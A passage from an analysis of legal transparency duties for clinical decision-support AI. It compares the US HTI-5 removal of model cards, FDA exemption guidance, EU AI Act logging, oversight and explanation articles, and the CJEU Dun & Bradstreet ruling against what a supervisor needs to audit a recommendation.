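ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The health department expects the whole HTI-5 rule, which covers more than the model cards, to save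 $1.55 billion.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the people who need model cards are a hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams. ONC is probably right about clinicians, since many of the GPs in the CAPSULE experiment ignored the program's reasons. But the GPs' behavior is weak evidence against a document that a committee reads once, before anyone uses the tool.

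Leaving safety to the FDA also creates a gap, because many decision tools in health records are exempt from its device review before sale. To qualify for the exemption, a developer should still describe the tool's data and validation to clinicians, so they will get some of what a model card contained. But the FDA's advice on how to do this is not binding. Hospitals that want the full list can write it into their contracts and ask for it again with each update, as Nonalgorithmic suggests.

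### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A clinical system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. This includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A system is also high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients, ranking of emergency calls or decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare services.

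Four articles bear on what a supervisor or patient can find out:

- **Article 12 (logging):** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- **Article 13 (transparency):** hospitals must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions have to cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, input data and oversight measures.
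- **Article 14 (human oversight):** the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it.
- **Article 86 (explanation):** a person whom a decision harms can obtain an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

Article 14 comes close to the accountability that Fox and Krause wanted, because it requires that a human supervisor be able to understand the system and intervene. But it does not specify what the screen must show, so a developer might comply by providing training, a clear display and a stop button, without listing the arguments for each option.

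Article 12 prescribes minimum contents for the log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include details such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The article does not require a clinical system's log to include the options or the probability of each one. Developers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, so a log may be deleted before a patient discovers a missed cancer.

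The right to an explanation is narrower still, because Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III, and only decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. A patient wrongly ranked as low priority by an emergency department could use it to ask about the triage system, but a patient misdiagnosed by a diagnostic program generally could not if the program is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

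The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new dates. The high-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to products under Annex I, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Systems already on the market by the new dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

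By October 2026, only one of the standards had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. For a supervisor, the Act's demands are extensive, but few concern the reasons for individual recommendations.

### Dun and Bradstreet: the logic "actually applied"

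The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives European patients another right, to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision that has serious effects on them. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien and Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that information must include.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

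The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. For a clinical system, this would resemble replaying the decision with one item changed. A hospital might tell a patient that the system would have recommended a specialist appointment if the record had included a family history of cancer.

If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the two interests. National law cannot exempt all such information from disclosure in advance.

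The ruling's phrase "actually applied" comes closer to requiring a faithful explanation than anything in the FDA's guidance or the AI Act. A plausible medical justification that played no part in the decision would not satisfy it. But the ruling gives no method for checking whether an explanation is faithful, and a company could easily believe an unfaithful explanation of its own model.

The right also has limited reach in medicine. It belongs to the patient, not the supervisor, and it generally does not apply when a clinician makes the decision after a real review. It would more likely apply if a service refused a prescription renewal and no doctor was involved. The boundary is not completely clear, because the Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might cover a clinical score that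 staff almost always follow, though both cases concerned credit.

### How the duties compare

The table sets these duties against the material that a supervisor needs to audit a choice.

| | FDA exemption | HTI-1 model card (until 28 December 2026) | AI Act, high-risk systems | *Dun & Bradstreet* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The model in general** | Purpose, method, data and validation | 31 attributes | Purpose, accuracy, risks and limits | The principles behind the result |
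| **Options for this patient** | A list or, in some cases, one option; no duty to show rejected ones | None | None specified | None specified |
| **Arguments for this patient** | How the logic applied to the patient | None | Main elements of the decision, on request, for Annex III uses | Procedure and principles actually applied |
| **Why information matters** | Relevance of each input; missing data | Only in general | Only in general, through the instructions | Possibly, how different data would change the result |
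| **Decision record** | None | None | Automatic logs, with few required contents | None |

Together, the duties cover the model well but the patient's case unevenly. None clearly requires a system to show the arguments against the option it recommends. One of the FDA's examples, a program that ranks cancer drugs and displays each drug's official warnings, comes close. The warnings would reveal a drug's general dangers, but not a finding in the patient's record that counts against the diagnosis.

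The duties also benefit different people. The FDA's recommendations serve the clinician making the decision, the model card served the hospital, and Article 86 and the GDPR give rights to the patient. A committee investigating a death would depend mostly on the logs. If a hospital used an exempt American program that displayed excellent reasons but did not store them, the committee could not recover what the clinician had seen.

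WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six American states, uses AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records from the pilot through a lawsuit. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, which a record of only the final decisions would not have shown.
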